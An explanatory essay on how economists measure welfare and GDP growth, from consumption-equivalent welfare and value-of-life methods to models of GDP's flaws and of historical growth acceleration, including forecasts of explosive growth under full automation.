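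The growth rate of welfare in consumption equivalents is the growth rate of consumption plus the percentage growth in life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year of life. In year 0, life expectancy is rising by 0.33% a year and the utility of a year is 4, so longer life adds 1.3 percentage points. By year 100, life expectancy is rising by only 0.25% a year, but the utility of a year has risen to 6, so longer life adds 1.5 points. The steady gain in years therefore adds a nearly steady percentage, and welfare grows by about 3.4% a year throughout.

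The exponential comes from the unit of measurement. With logarithmic utility, adding one unit of utility to a year requires multiplying consumption by 2.7, so utility that rises in a straight line becomes an exponential when converted into consumption. Consumption equivalents are useful for comparing a gain in health with a gain in income. But a 31-fold rise means that people would need enormous amounts of extra consumption to make up for going back to shorter, poorer lives, not that their lives are 31 times as good.

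### What longer life has been worth

Jones and Klenow's estimate of about one percentage point a year implies that longer life contributed roughly half as much to welfare as rising consumption did. An earlier, rougher calculation by Nordhaus suggested that the two were equally important over the twentieth century. Jones and Klenow's result depends partly on the value they assign to an American life. The typical gap between welfare growth and income growth is 0.85 points with a value of $5 million instead of $6 million, and 1.1 points with $7 million. Sub-Saharan Africa did not share in the gain from longer life during the period they studied.

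Adhami and colleagues value a year of American life in 2006 at $185,000, using estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Consumption per person was $38,000, so a year of life was worth 4.87 years of consumption. At that value, an American would need almost 5% more consumption to make up for a life 1% shorter.

Further medical progress that halved death rates at every age would raise life expectancy in rich countries by only about a tenth. But by this rough estimate, it would be worth as much as a 63% rise in consumption, or 24 years of economic growth at 2%.

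### Does adding more people count as growth?

All the measures so far describe the average person. World population has more than doubled since 1960, and whether that makes the world better is an ethical question that economists usually avoid by reporting growth per person. Adhami and colleagues work out what growth looks like if additional people count. They define total welfare as the number of people, N, multiplied by the average utility of a year, u(c), and derive

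growth in consumption-equivalent welfare = v(c) × population growth + growth in consumption per person

The factor v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Adding 1% more people with average lives raises total utility by 1%, but raising everyone's consumption by 1% raises it by less because marginal utility diminishes. If v(c) is 2.7, consumption has to rise by 2.7% to add as much utility as 1% more people.

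The table gives yearly averages for 1960 to 2019.

| | Consumption per person | Population | Value-of-life factor | Total welfare in consumption equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% |
| Average of 101 countries | 2.1% | 1.8% | 2.7 | 6.2% |

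Counting additional people triples the average growth rate, from 2.1% to 6.2%, and changes the ranking of countries, with Mexico overtaking Japan and China. Since 1500, world consumption per person has risen about twentyfold, while total welfare in consumption equivalents has risen 3,700-fold.

These numbers are very sensitive to the curvature of utility. Adhami and colleagues' population-weighted average is 5.9%. It falls to 4.4% if they halve the value of an American life, and rises to 15.8% if γ is two-thirds instead of 1. With the lower γ, Ethiopia's welfare would have grown by 30% a year for six decades, which is hard to believe.

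Even the 6.2% is in consumption equivalents, so it overstates how fast total utility grew. Dividing the growth rate by the value-of-life factor converts it to growth in utility. For the United States, 6.5% divided by 4.4 is about 1.5% a year, of which 1.0 points came from population growth and only 0.5 from higher consumption. Total utility can therefore grow exponentially while the population does, even if each person's utility rises in a straight line. In the same formula, a shrinking population reduces total utility. In Japan in the 2010s, consumption per person rose by 0.4% a year, but Adhami and colleagues find that total welfare fell by 0.3% a year.

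All of this rests on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. On this view, creating a new person with a good life is as valuable as adding the same amount of welfare to the lives of people who already exist. Adhami and colleagues treat births and longer lives alike. They assume that an American who would need 5% more consumption to accept a 1% shorter life would need the same to accept a 1% chance of never having been born. This assumption matters a great deal because, in 24 countries with suitable data, about three-quarters of population growth came from additional lives and a quarter from longer ones.

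The best-known objection to total utilitarianism is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". A huge population whose lives are barely worth living could count as better than a smaller population of very happy people, because its total welfare could be higher. Judging by average welfare avoids this, but then removing people with good but below-average lives would count as an improvement. Others think that creating a happy person benefits nobody, because that person would not otherwise have existed to miss anything. Adhami and colleagues claim only that the choice between these views makes a large difference to measured progress, not that the total view is right.

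Counting farmed animals could change the result even more. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, most of them chickens, and the number has grown much faster than the human population. If these animals' lives are bad enough, and their suffering matters enough compared with human welfare, total welfare may have fallen while people became richer. If their lives are worth living, the growth of farming would count as a gain. Economists can't settle this with the methods they use for people, because those methods rely on how much consumption people would give up for a longer life, and there is no comparable evidence for animals.

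## Do GDP figures show how fast living standards have risen?

Economists who estimate how fast welfare has grown usually start from real GDP or real consumption. Each combines thousands of goods, from haircuts to laptops, into a single number, and statisticians have to decide how much each good counts. Their method works well from one year to the next, but over several decades, as people start buying things that did not exist before, its results can have little to do with how well people live.

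### How statisticians calculate real growth

Statisticians work out how fast the quantity of each good grew, then average the growth rates, giving more weight to goods on which people spend more:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here g is growth in real consumption, gᵢ is growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is that good's share of all spending. Suppose people spend 80% of their money on housing and 20% on electronics. If the quantity of housing grows by 1% a year and the quantity of electronics by 10%, then g = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If electronics later become so cheap that people spend only 5% of their money on them, g falls to 1.45%, even though the quantity of each good is still growing as fast as before.

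Each year, statisticians calculate GDP growth as an average of the growth in different goods, weighted by new spending shares, and they multiply the yearly results together to get the level of GDP. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, points out that the growth rates are therefore calculated first, and the exponential curve of American GDP comes from chaining them. The curve shows that the weighted average has been steady for a long time, but not that the quantity or quality of any particular good has grown exponentially.

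Using one year's prices permanently would avoid the changing weights but give more absurd results. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. Measured at last year's price for orange juice, output would rise enormously, though hardly anyone would be better off.

### The price of light

The classic evidence that official figures understate progress concerns lighting. People buy candles and bulbs for light, but a traditional price index tracks product prices and largely misses the gain when people switch to a better product. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated the price of light itself, going back to Babylonian times.

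Nordhaus measured light in lumen-hours. A candle gives off 13 lumens and a typical modern bulb almost 100 times as much, so the bulb produces 1,000 lumen-hours in less than an hour. Producing the same light from firewood took about 60 hours of gathering and chopping, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Nordhaus calculates that lighting became 900 times as efficient between 1800 and 1992, improving by 3.5% a year, in a passage quoted by AIER, an American research institute. Buying 1,000 lumen-hours took more than six hours of work when Karl Marx was a child and 1.1 hours by the time he was writing *Das Kapital*.

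Measured against this "true" price, traditional indexes understated the growth in lighting output since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or more than 3.5% a year. The effect on total growth depends on how much people spend on light. If it is 1% of their budget, correcting the error adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. Nordhaus concluded that growth in real wages may have been significantly understated, but that would require similar errors for many other goods. Medicine and transport are plausible candidates, but bread and haircuts have improved far less than lighting.

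### Free goods

A more recent problem is that GDP values free products at their price, which is zero. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and can now buy a $300 phone with an equally good camera built in. Her spending on the two falls by $200, and so does their contribution to GDP, although she has lost nothing. If she spends the $200 on something else, total GDP returns to its earlier level, but she is $200 better off. Statisticians can correct for this by treating the new phone as a better product, but in the United States they only began doing so for phone hardware in 2018.

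GDP-B (the B is for "benefits") adds to GDP the value that people get from new and free goods. To estimate it, researchers ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product for a month, and carry out some of the deals so that people have a reason to answer honestly. In 2017, American Facebook users valued a year's access at about $506 each, which came to $102 billion across 202 million users, or 0.5% of GDP. Official growth averaged 1.83% a year from 2003 to 2017, and including Facebook adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year.

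Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked 213 Dutch students how much they would have to be paid to go without their phone cameras, and sealed the lenses of those whose offers they accepted with tape that would break if peeled off. The median student wanted about €68 a month, with a plausible range of €34 to €137. A manufacturer was selling a pair of replacement cameras for €70. From this, the 2023 draft calculates that cameras added 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth (its abstract gives 0.63 for smartphone improvements). The calculation converts the monthly value to a quarterly one by multiplying by four, but a quarter has three months, and multiplying by three gives about 0.16.

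*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, applies the same method to chatbots. It estimates that the yearly benefit to American users, beyond what they pay, rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $172 billion in March 2026, or roughly half a percent of American GDP. Users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up all such tools for a month, but the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users receive most of the benefit.

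These surveys may overstate the value of social products. Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay on it loses touch with them, and might accept much less money to quit if everyone else did too. Researchers also cannot go back and ask people in 1950 how much they would have wanted for giving up radio. That missing comparison matters because free goods hide an acceleration in progress only if GDP omits more of their value now than it did in the age of free broadcasting.

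### When tastes change with income

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, regards all these as measurement errors that good enough surveys could correct, but he thinks GDP would still have a deeper fault. The growth formula gives a consistent measure of living standards only if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are "homothetic", meaning that someone whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything. In that case, real consumption rises exactly in step with an index of utility. But real people don't behave like this, since the poor spend a far larger share of their money on food than the rich do.

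When spending shares change with income, measured growth depends on the path the economy takes as well as on where it starts and finishes. Suppose a product comes into fashion and its output doubles when it makes up 10% of spending, which adds 10% to GDP. Years later, when it makes up only 1% of spending, its output halves, which subtracts 0.5%. People have exactly what they started with, but measured GDP is 9.5% higher.

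Trammell's main example has two goods. At first the economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are established, their number grows by 1% a year. There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy food or music in one day. As food becomes abundant, extra food becomes almost worthless, and people spend a growing share of their money on music. When they spend half of it on music, GDP grows by 3% a year. When they spend 90%, it grows by 1.4%, and eventually the rate approaches 1%.

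People in this economy are clearly better off, because they eat as much as they would have without the invention and have music as well. Yet their GDP falls further and further behind that of a world without quartets, because growth of 1% a year multiplies GDP by 2.7 in a century, while growth of 5% multiplies it by more than 130. If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall even further. People in the two worlds would have the same food and nothing else, but their GDP figures would be very different.

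Jones and Klenow found that GDP tracks welfare closely across countries despite its flaws. Trammell explains this by extending the example. After food and quartets come haircuts, growing at 5/3% a year, then a fourth good growing at 5/4%, and so on. A world that invents n goods ends up growing at (5/n)% a year, so more inventions mean better lives but slower growth. Within any one of these worlds, however, countries with higher GDP can afford more of everything, and later decades are better than earlier ones. Comparisons between countries or decades therefore can't show whether a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth.

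Some newer goods improve faster than older ones. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown far faster than the output of musical performances. But Trammell suggests that a wider range of goods might slow measured growth, because researchers have to divide their effort among more products and because producers who learn from experience learn slowly while their output is small.

### Exploding productivity and steady GDP

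Trammell also has a model in which productivity becomes infinite for one good after another while GDP growth never changes. He gives the example of books. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so in that sense the book has already had its singularity. Readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The model has infinitely many goods, each labelled by the time n when it becomes free. At an earlier time t, one unit of money buys 1/(n − t) units of the good, so productivity grows hyperbolically. Consuming x units of a good gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. With the budget that Trammell assumes, people buy only goods that will become free within one period, and they buy −ln(n − t) units of each. The table shows how one good changes as t approaches n.

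| Periods until free | Quantity bought | Spending share (average = 1) | Growth rate per period | Share × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.379 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.386 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.921 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.184 | 2,171% | 400% |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.028 | 14,476% | 400% |

As a good becomes nearly free, its growth rate rises sharply and its share of spending falls toward zero. These effects cancel exactly, so GDP grows by 400% per period forever. A period can be any length. If it lasts 200 years, GDP grows by 2% a year. Utility, meanwhile, rises by one unit per period.

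The exact cancellation comes from the formulas Trammell chose, and other choices would make GDP growth rise or fall. He tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He supports this with evidence that several important kinds of goods took a rising share of spending as they became more abundant, then a falling share once people had nearly enough of them.

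### Exponential GDP without exponential growth in anything

Horii's theory leads to the reverse problem, that GDP can grow exponentially when nothing in the economy does. This requires that a constant number of new goods arrive each year, that each good's quality-adjusted price fall relative to those of newer goods as it ages, and that people spend only a limited amount on very old goods. GDP growth is then the average rate at which goods get cheaper relative to income, weighted by their shares of spending. That average can stay constant because new goods keep replacing old ones in people's budgets.

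In Horii's basic model, the long-run growth rate is

g = β × (ψ − ε) / (1 − ε)

Here β is how fast productivity rises for a new good, ψ is how much past improvement helps with further improvement, and ε is how strongly demand responds to price. In his numerical example, β is 4%, ψ is 0.9 and ε is 0.8, so GDP grows by 2% a year. But productivity growth for any one good slows from 4% a year at first to 2% after 250 years and 0.8% after 1,000.

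People in the model do become better off as GDP grows exponentially, though their utility eventually rises only linearly, because each new good adds a limited amount. Horii also calculates how much extra money people would need, at today's prices and with today's goods, to be as well off as people in the future. That amount grows hyperbolically, rising faster than exponentially and becoming infinite at a finite date, less than 200 years ahead with the numbers above. Beyond that date no amount of money would be enough, because today's goods can provide only so much utility. Horii asks whether the reader would accept an unlimited budget to live 200 years ago, without modern medicine. For anyone who would refuse, the gain since then is infinite in money terms.

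In a variant of the model, people tire of older products, as they do with clothes. GDP keeps growing as they switch to newer ones, but their utility stays flat. Advertising that makes new products seem more attractive than they are would also raise measured growth.

An example from an online discussion uses simpler arithmetic. An economy has about 100 established products whose output never changes, and every ten years someone invents a new one. For a decade the new product takes 10% of spending and its output grows by 50% a year, which adds 5% a year to GDP. Then everyone who wants it has it, its price drops, and its output levels off just as the next product arrives. After 100 years people can choose from 110 products instead of 100, and GDP is 132 times as large.

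One could object that GDP measures the value of what people buy, not the number of products, and that consumers in this economy are buying exponentially more value. But a new product enters GDP at roughly its early price multiplied by its later quantity. If people always spend the same fraction of their income on the latest gadget, new gadgets arriving at a slow, constant rate are enough to make GDP grow exponentially. Economists can reasonably call this exponential growth in value, but it doesn't follow that people's power to do things in the world has grown exponentially. Necessities in this economy, for instance, are no more plentiful than before.

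The objection has some force. If people keep spending a tenth of their income on a product while its price falls to about 1/58 of the original, their choices suggest that the fall is worth about as much to them as a 50% rise in income. American statistics would also give a figure of about 62 rather than 132, because they average the results from the first year's prices and the second year's. Still, the example shows why GDP should not be treated as a measure of physical output or technological power.

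### Inferring living standards from the price of safety

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose a way to estimate utility growth without adding up goods. Their motivating example is the banker Nathan Rothschild, then the richest man in the world, who died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Having more of the goods that existed at the time would not have helped him.

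Their method uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). In an example from Pethokoukis's *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year. Together, 10,000 of these workers receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

Someone who dies loses the utility of the rest of their life, W. Someone who pays for safety gives up the utility those dollars would have bought, which is U′ per dollar. People stop buying safety when another dollar spent on it is worth no more than a dollar spent on anything else, so

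VSL = W / U′

Rearranging gives W = VSL × U′, so the growth rate of lifetime utility is the growth rate of the VSL plus the growth rate of U′. The growth rate of U′ is normally negative, because an extra dollar adds less utility as people get richer and prices rise.

Nobody can observe U′, but interest rates give a clue to how fast it changes. A dollar saved at an interest rate i becomes 1 + i dollars next year, while people discount next year's utility at some rate ρ simply because it comes later. If they are saving the right amount, they have nothing to gain from moving another dollar from one year to the next. That can be true only if an extra dollar loses value at about i − ρ a year. Therefore

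growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

If the VSL grows by 6% a year, the interest rate is 5% and ρ is 1%, lifetime utility grows by 2% a year. The VSL and the interest rate can both be nominal, so the method needs no price index. In principle it also captures the value of new goods, cleaner air and political freedom, since these affect how much people want to stay alive.

In their slides on this work, Trammell and Jones give estimates for the United States, with ρ set at 1%. The VSL figures up to 1980 come from comparing the wages of young men in more and less dangerous jobs. The 2024 figure is the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million.

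| Period | VSL growth, a year | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

By this estimate, lifetime utility has risen 6.9-fold since 1940. If Trammell and Jones instead assume that the VSL rose in proportion to income, the increase is 5.1-fold. Conventional calculations, which apply a fixed logarithmic or similar utility function to consumption growth, give about a doubling. Whether welfare has grown exponentially depends largely on which estimate is right. A 5.1-fold rise in 84 years is 1.9% a year, so lifetime utility would have grown about as fast as consumption per person.

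This path is hard to believe, however. Estimated lifetime utility rose to 8.7 times its 1940 level by 1980 and has since fallen by a fifth. Yet life expectancy has risen by several years since 1980, and it is hard to see what could have outweighed that and all the new products introduced over the same period. The fall probably appears because the two sources of VSL figures don't match. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that extending the series to the present with government figures would not reveal much, because different ways of estimating the VSL give such different values. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) are harsher, arguing in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* that taking the median of widely divergent studies creates an illusion of scientific consensus.

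The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones use the rate on US Treasury bills plus one percentage point, because investors accept a low return on bills for their convenience. Over 84 years, each further point divides the result by about 2.3. With the bill rate alone, the 5.1-fold gain becomes 11.9-fold. With the bill rate plus two points, it is 2.2-fold, about the same as the conventional estimate. With the bill rate plus four points, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The formula also assumes that savers can buy annuities that pay survivors a higher return to make up for the risk of dying. Without such annuities, the estimates rise to between 12.8-fold and 17.3-fold. Trammell and Jones call their calculation "just suggestive", which seems right, because plausible inputs give results ranging from a large loss to an enormous gain.

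Even if the inputs are correct, utility may not have grown as fast as the formula implies. In his earlier post, which covers mainly 1940 to 1980, Trammell lists four other explanations:

- The VSL may have grown more slowly than the wage studies suggest.
- People may have become more averse to death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are, for instance because they stopped believing in heaven.
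- Workers may have changed their beliefs about danger. If they once underestimated the risks of coal mining, or now overestimate them, the pay they demand would rise even if they valued their lives no more than before.
- Extra dollars may have lost value faster than savers expected. People who were saving in case of another Depression, which never came, would have accepted low interest rates even while they were getting richer quickly.

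Trammell thinks the gap between the two estimates is too large for any one explanation, and treats the result as slight evidence for all four and for faster utility growth.

### GDP after full automation

Trammell applies the same doubts to forecasts of AI and growth. In the simplest argument for an explosion in GDP, robots can make everything, including more robots. If each robot can build A robots a year, and the economy devotes a fraction s of its capacity to building them, the number of robots and their output both grow at a rate of s × A. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell takes that as a lower limit on how fast machines could eventually copy themselves. GDP would then grow at least a million times as fast as it does today.

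He finds the argument powerful and regards this outcome as a natural central case if people automate everything. But robots could also invent new goods, and if output of those goods grew more slowly, spending would shift towards them and hold down GDP growth. He estimates a 50% chance that peak growth in a fully automated economy would be between ten and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it would be lower.

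He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply holds GDP back permanently before growth has risen more than tenfold. It might be a natural resource that production needs, which would be an ordinary weak link, or it might be natural beaches, historical artefacts or the company of other people. If people had everything else in abundance and spent nearly all their money on beaches, GDP could hardly grow, because nobody can make more of them. A government could make GDP grow explosively again by banning the renting of beaches, but the ban would leave people worse off.

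Combining these odds, Trammell estimates a 50% chance that GDP growth will never exceed about ten times its current rate, roughly the threshold for explosive growth. Even if GDP growth stayed low, output of everything people buy today might still have exploded. He would therefore use energy use to measure how fast civilisation is consuming the universe's resources, an improved version of the VSL method to measure how well off people are, and perhaps GDP to measure how fast the world feels as if it is changing.

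## Has economic growth accelerated through history?

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Researchers disagree about how growth accelerated. If it sped up continuously as the economy got bigger, the trend might resume and lead to something like an economic singularity. If it jumped once or twice and then settled down, the past gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

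The faults of GDP matter less for most of this period than they do today. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so world output mostly followed population, which researchers often use in place of output.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

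population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%. It reaches infinity late in 2026, with a stated error of plus or minus five and a half years. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the choice of Friday 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate more effectively against hunger and other dangers and might grow faster. They didn't expect an infinite population, and they joked about the formula's extreme results. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe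 existed, and implies that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Their serious proposal was to cut the average family to slightly more than two children.

The table compares the formula with estimates up to 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and with the World Bank's figure for 2023.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
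|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 billion | 0.43 billion |
| 1800 | 0.83 billion | 0.90 billion |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

A hyperbola can seem to fit long after the process behind it has changed. The doomsday forecast looked excellent for thirty years, and Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about half-way to doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by 2020 it had halved. To stay on the curve, it would have had to reach 3% by 1994 and 29% by 2023. Actual growth fell below the required rate during the 1970s, but the total took another twenty years to fall behind.

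Yakovenko fits the slowdown in population growth with a new curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The early peak largely results from his choice of formula, which turns the date when population would have become infinite into the date when it peaks. The United Nations expects population to keep growing into the 2080s.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer turned the idea behind the doomsday curve into an economic model. He starts with a farming economy that has a fixed amount of land:

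output = A × p^α

Here A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is less than 1, because each additional worker on the same land adds less food than the one before.

He then makes two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: when technology improves, population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea costs the same to discover whether ten people use it or ten million, so a larger population improves technology at a faster rate:

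growth rate of A = g × p

Here g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Suppose α is two-thirds. Then 10% better technology supports 33% more people at the same standard of living. If ten million people improve technology by 0.01% a year, population grows by 0.03% a year. Once there are a hundred million people, they improve technology by 0.1% a year, and population grows by 0.3% a year.

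The model applies to the world as a whole, because countries copy each other's ideas. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer, because it was better able to use technology invented elsewhere.

If the model were exactly right, the growth rate divided by population would never change. The last column of this table shows that ratio, calculated from Kremer's figures.

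| Period | Population at start | Growth a year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| AD 1–200 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
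| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The model fits well between 1500 and 1970, apart from interruptions such as the early seventeenth century, when war in Europe and the collapse of the Ming dynasty stopped growth. Before 1500 there is no clear pattern. Kremer acknowledges that his simplest version also fails to predict the recent slowdown, and offers a more general one in which people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

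He also compares societies that had no contact with each other for thousands of years, such as those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those that began with more people later grew faster in population and technology. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on one trend over time. But there are only a handful of such societies, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate.

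### How growth can reach infinity

The economist David Roodman studied gross world product (GWP) instead of population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the equation

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

This is the growth equation from the first section with r written as 1 + B. Here y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s × y^B. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, as in Kremer's simplest model. If B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate, the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large.

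Starting from y₀ at time 0, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

When B is above 0, the expression in brackets shrinks as time passes. Because the power outside is negative, y becomes infinite when the brackets reach zero, at time

t = y₀^(−B) / (s × B)

The starting growth rate is s × y₀^B, so this equals 1 / (B × starting growth rate). An economy growing at 3.5% a year would reach infinity in about 29 years if B were 1, in 52 years if it were 0.55, and in 286 years if it were 0.1.

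Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, or about 0.68 times as long when B is 0.55. The table starts from the doubling between 2000 and 2019, which took 19 years.

| Doublings after 2019 | Length of the latest one | Year it ends | Output compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 years | 2032 | 2 times |
| 2 | 8.9 years | 2041 | 4 times |
| 3 | 6.1 years | 2047 | 8 times |
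| 5 | 2.8 years | 2054 | 32 times |
| 10 | 5 months | 2059 | 1,024 times |
| All | | 2060 | Infinite |

The whole infinite series fits into about 41 years.

Kremer's feedback loop depends on population growth, but investment can produce the same acceleration. In Roodman's example for Coefficient Giving, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can add four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output would rise 49-fold. The example leaves out wear and tear, and assumes that research yields returns as reliably as building another factory.

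### A model with room for plagues and luck

A smooth curve can't show how much of history was due to chance. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the equation, using mathematics that economists developed for pricing stock options. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy produces fewer ideas.

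His main data series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. It starts at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices (4 million people living on $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. From these data he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

He then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output became infinite before 3000 BC, and in others it was still finite in AD 5000. Most of the real data fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so actual history looks typical of the model.

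When Roodman's model is run from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69 if the model's equation is right. The calculation allows for bad luck and for errors in estimating B, but not for the possibility that growth follows some other rule.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with the next observation. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, even though by then the model had data from the early industrial era. Growth in recent decades has been slower than predicted, and all four observations since 1990 were low in the predicted range. If the model were right,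 the errors would have been scattered at random instead of coming in runs. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. Real inventions take time to spread, and that alone would prevent it. When he added natural resources to a version of the model without random shocks, output exploded, used up the resources and then collapsed. He thinks the equations show that the economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and could shoot upwards or crash.

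### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) explains the same history with the jumps in growth described in the first section, and calls each period of exponential growth a "mode". The table gives Hanson's preferred estimates.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
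| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this account a new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, growing quickly while everything else grows slowly. For a long time it hardly affects the total, and then it takes over. To combine an old mode, x, with a new one, y, Hanson uses

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

A high value of a means a sudden change, and a value near zero a gradual one. He estimates 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggests that farmers took over quickly because they competed with hunters for the same land, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better tools for farms.

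Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But Hanson's curve has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so his curve should fit better even if the theory behind it is wrong.

A fairer test is to predict data that the model has not used. Hanson fitted his models to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the next hundred years with what happened. Output grew 37-fold. A simpler version that adds four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. His preferred version has also done badly since he published it. For 2020, when the farming and industrial modes contribute equally in the model, it implies growth of about 5.5% a year, but actual growth has been nearer 3.5%.

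Each growth mode in Hanson's preferred version grew 150 to 240 times as fast as its predecessor. (For hunting, he uses the evolution of larger animal brains as the predecessor.) Another jump of that size would make output double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought this might happen within a century. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

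Hanson extrapolates from three jumps, one of which is in brain size rather than output. He also has no firm way to date the next one. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120.

Roodman points out that, taken literally, the model implies that industry was already growing among our ape-like ancestors, though it was too small to notice. He also observes that a series of such jumps would itself lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the last, all the later modes fit into a finite time, as the doublings of a hyperbola do.

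### How good are the ancient data?

Most estimates of ancient population are educated guesses. China and Rome held censuses, but for most places and periods no count exists. For prehistory, researchers have often worked out which regions people lived in and multiplied the area of those regions by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. This method produces slow growth almost automatically, because people gradually spread to new continents.

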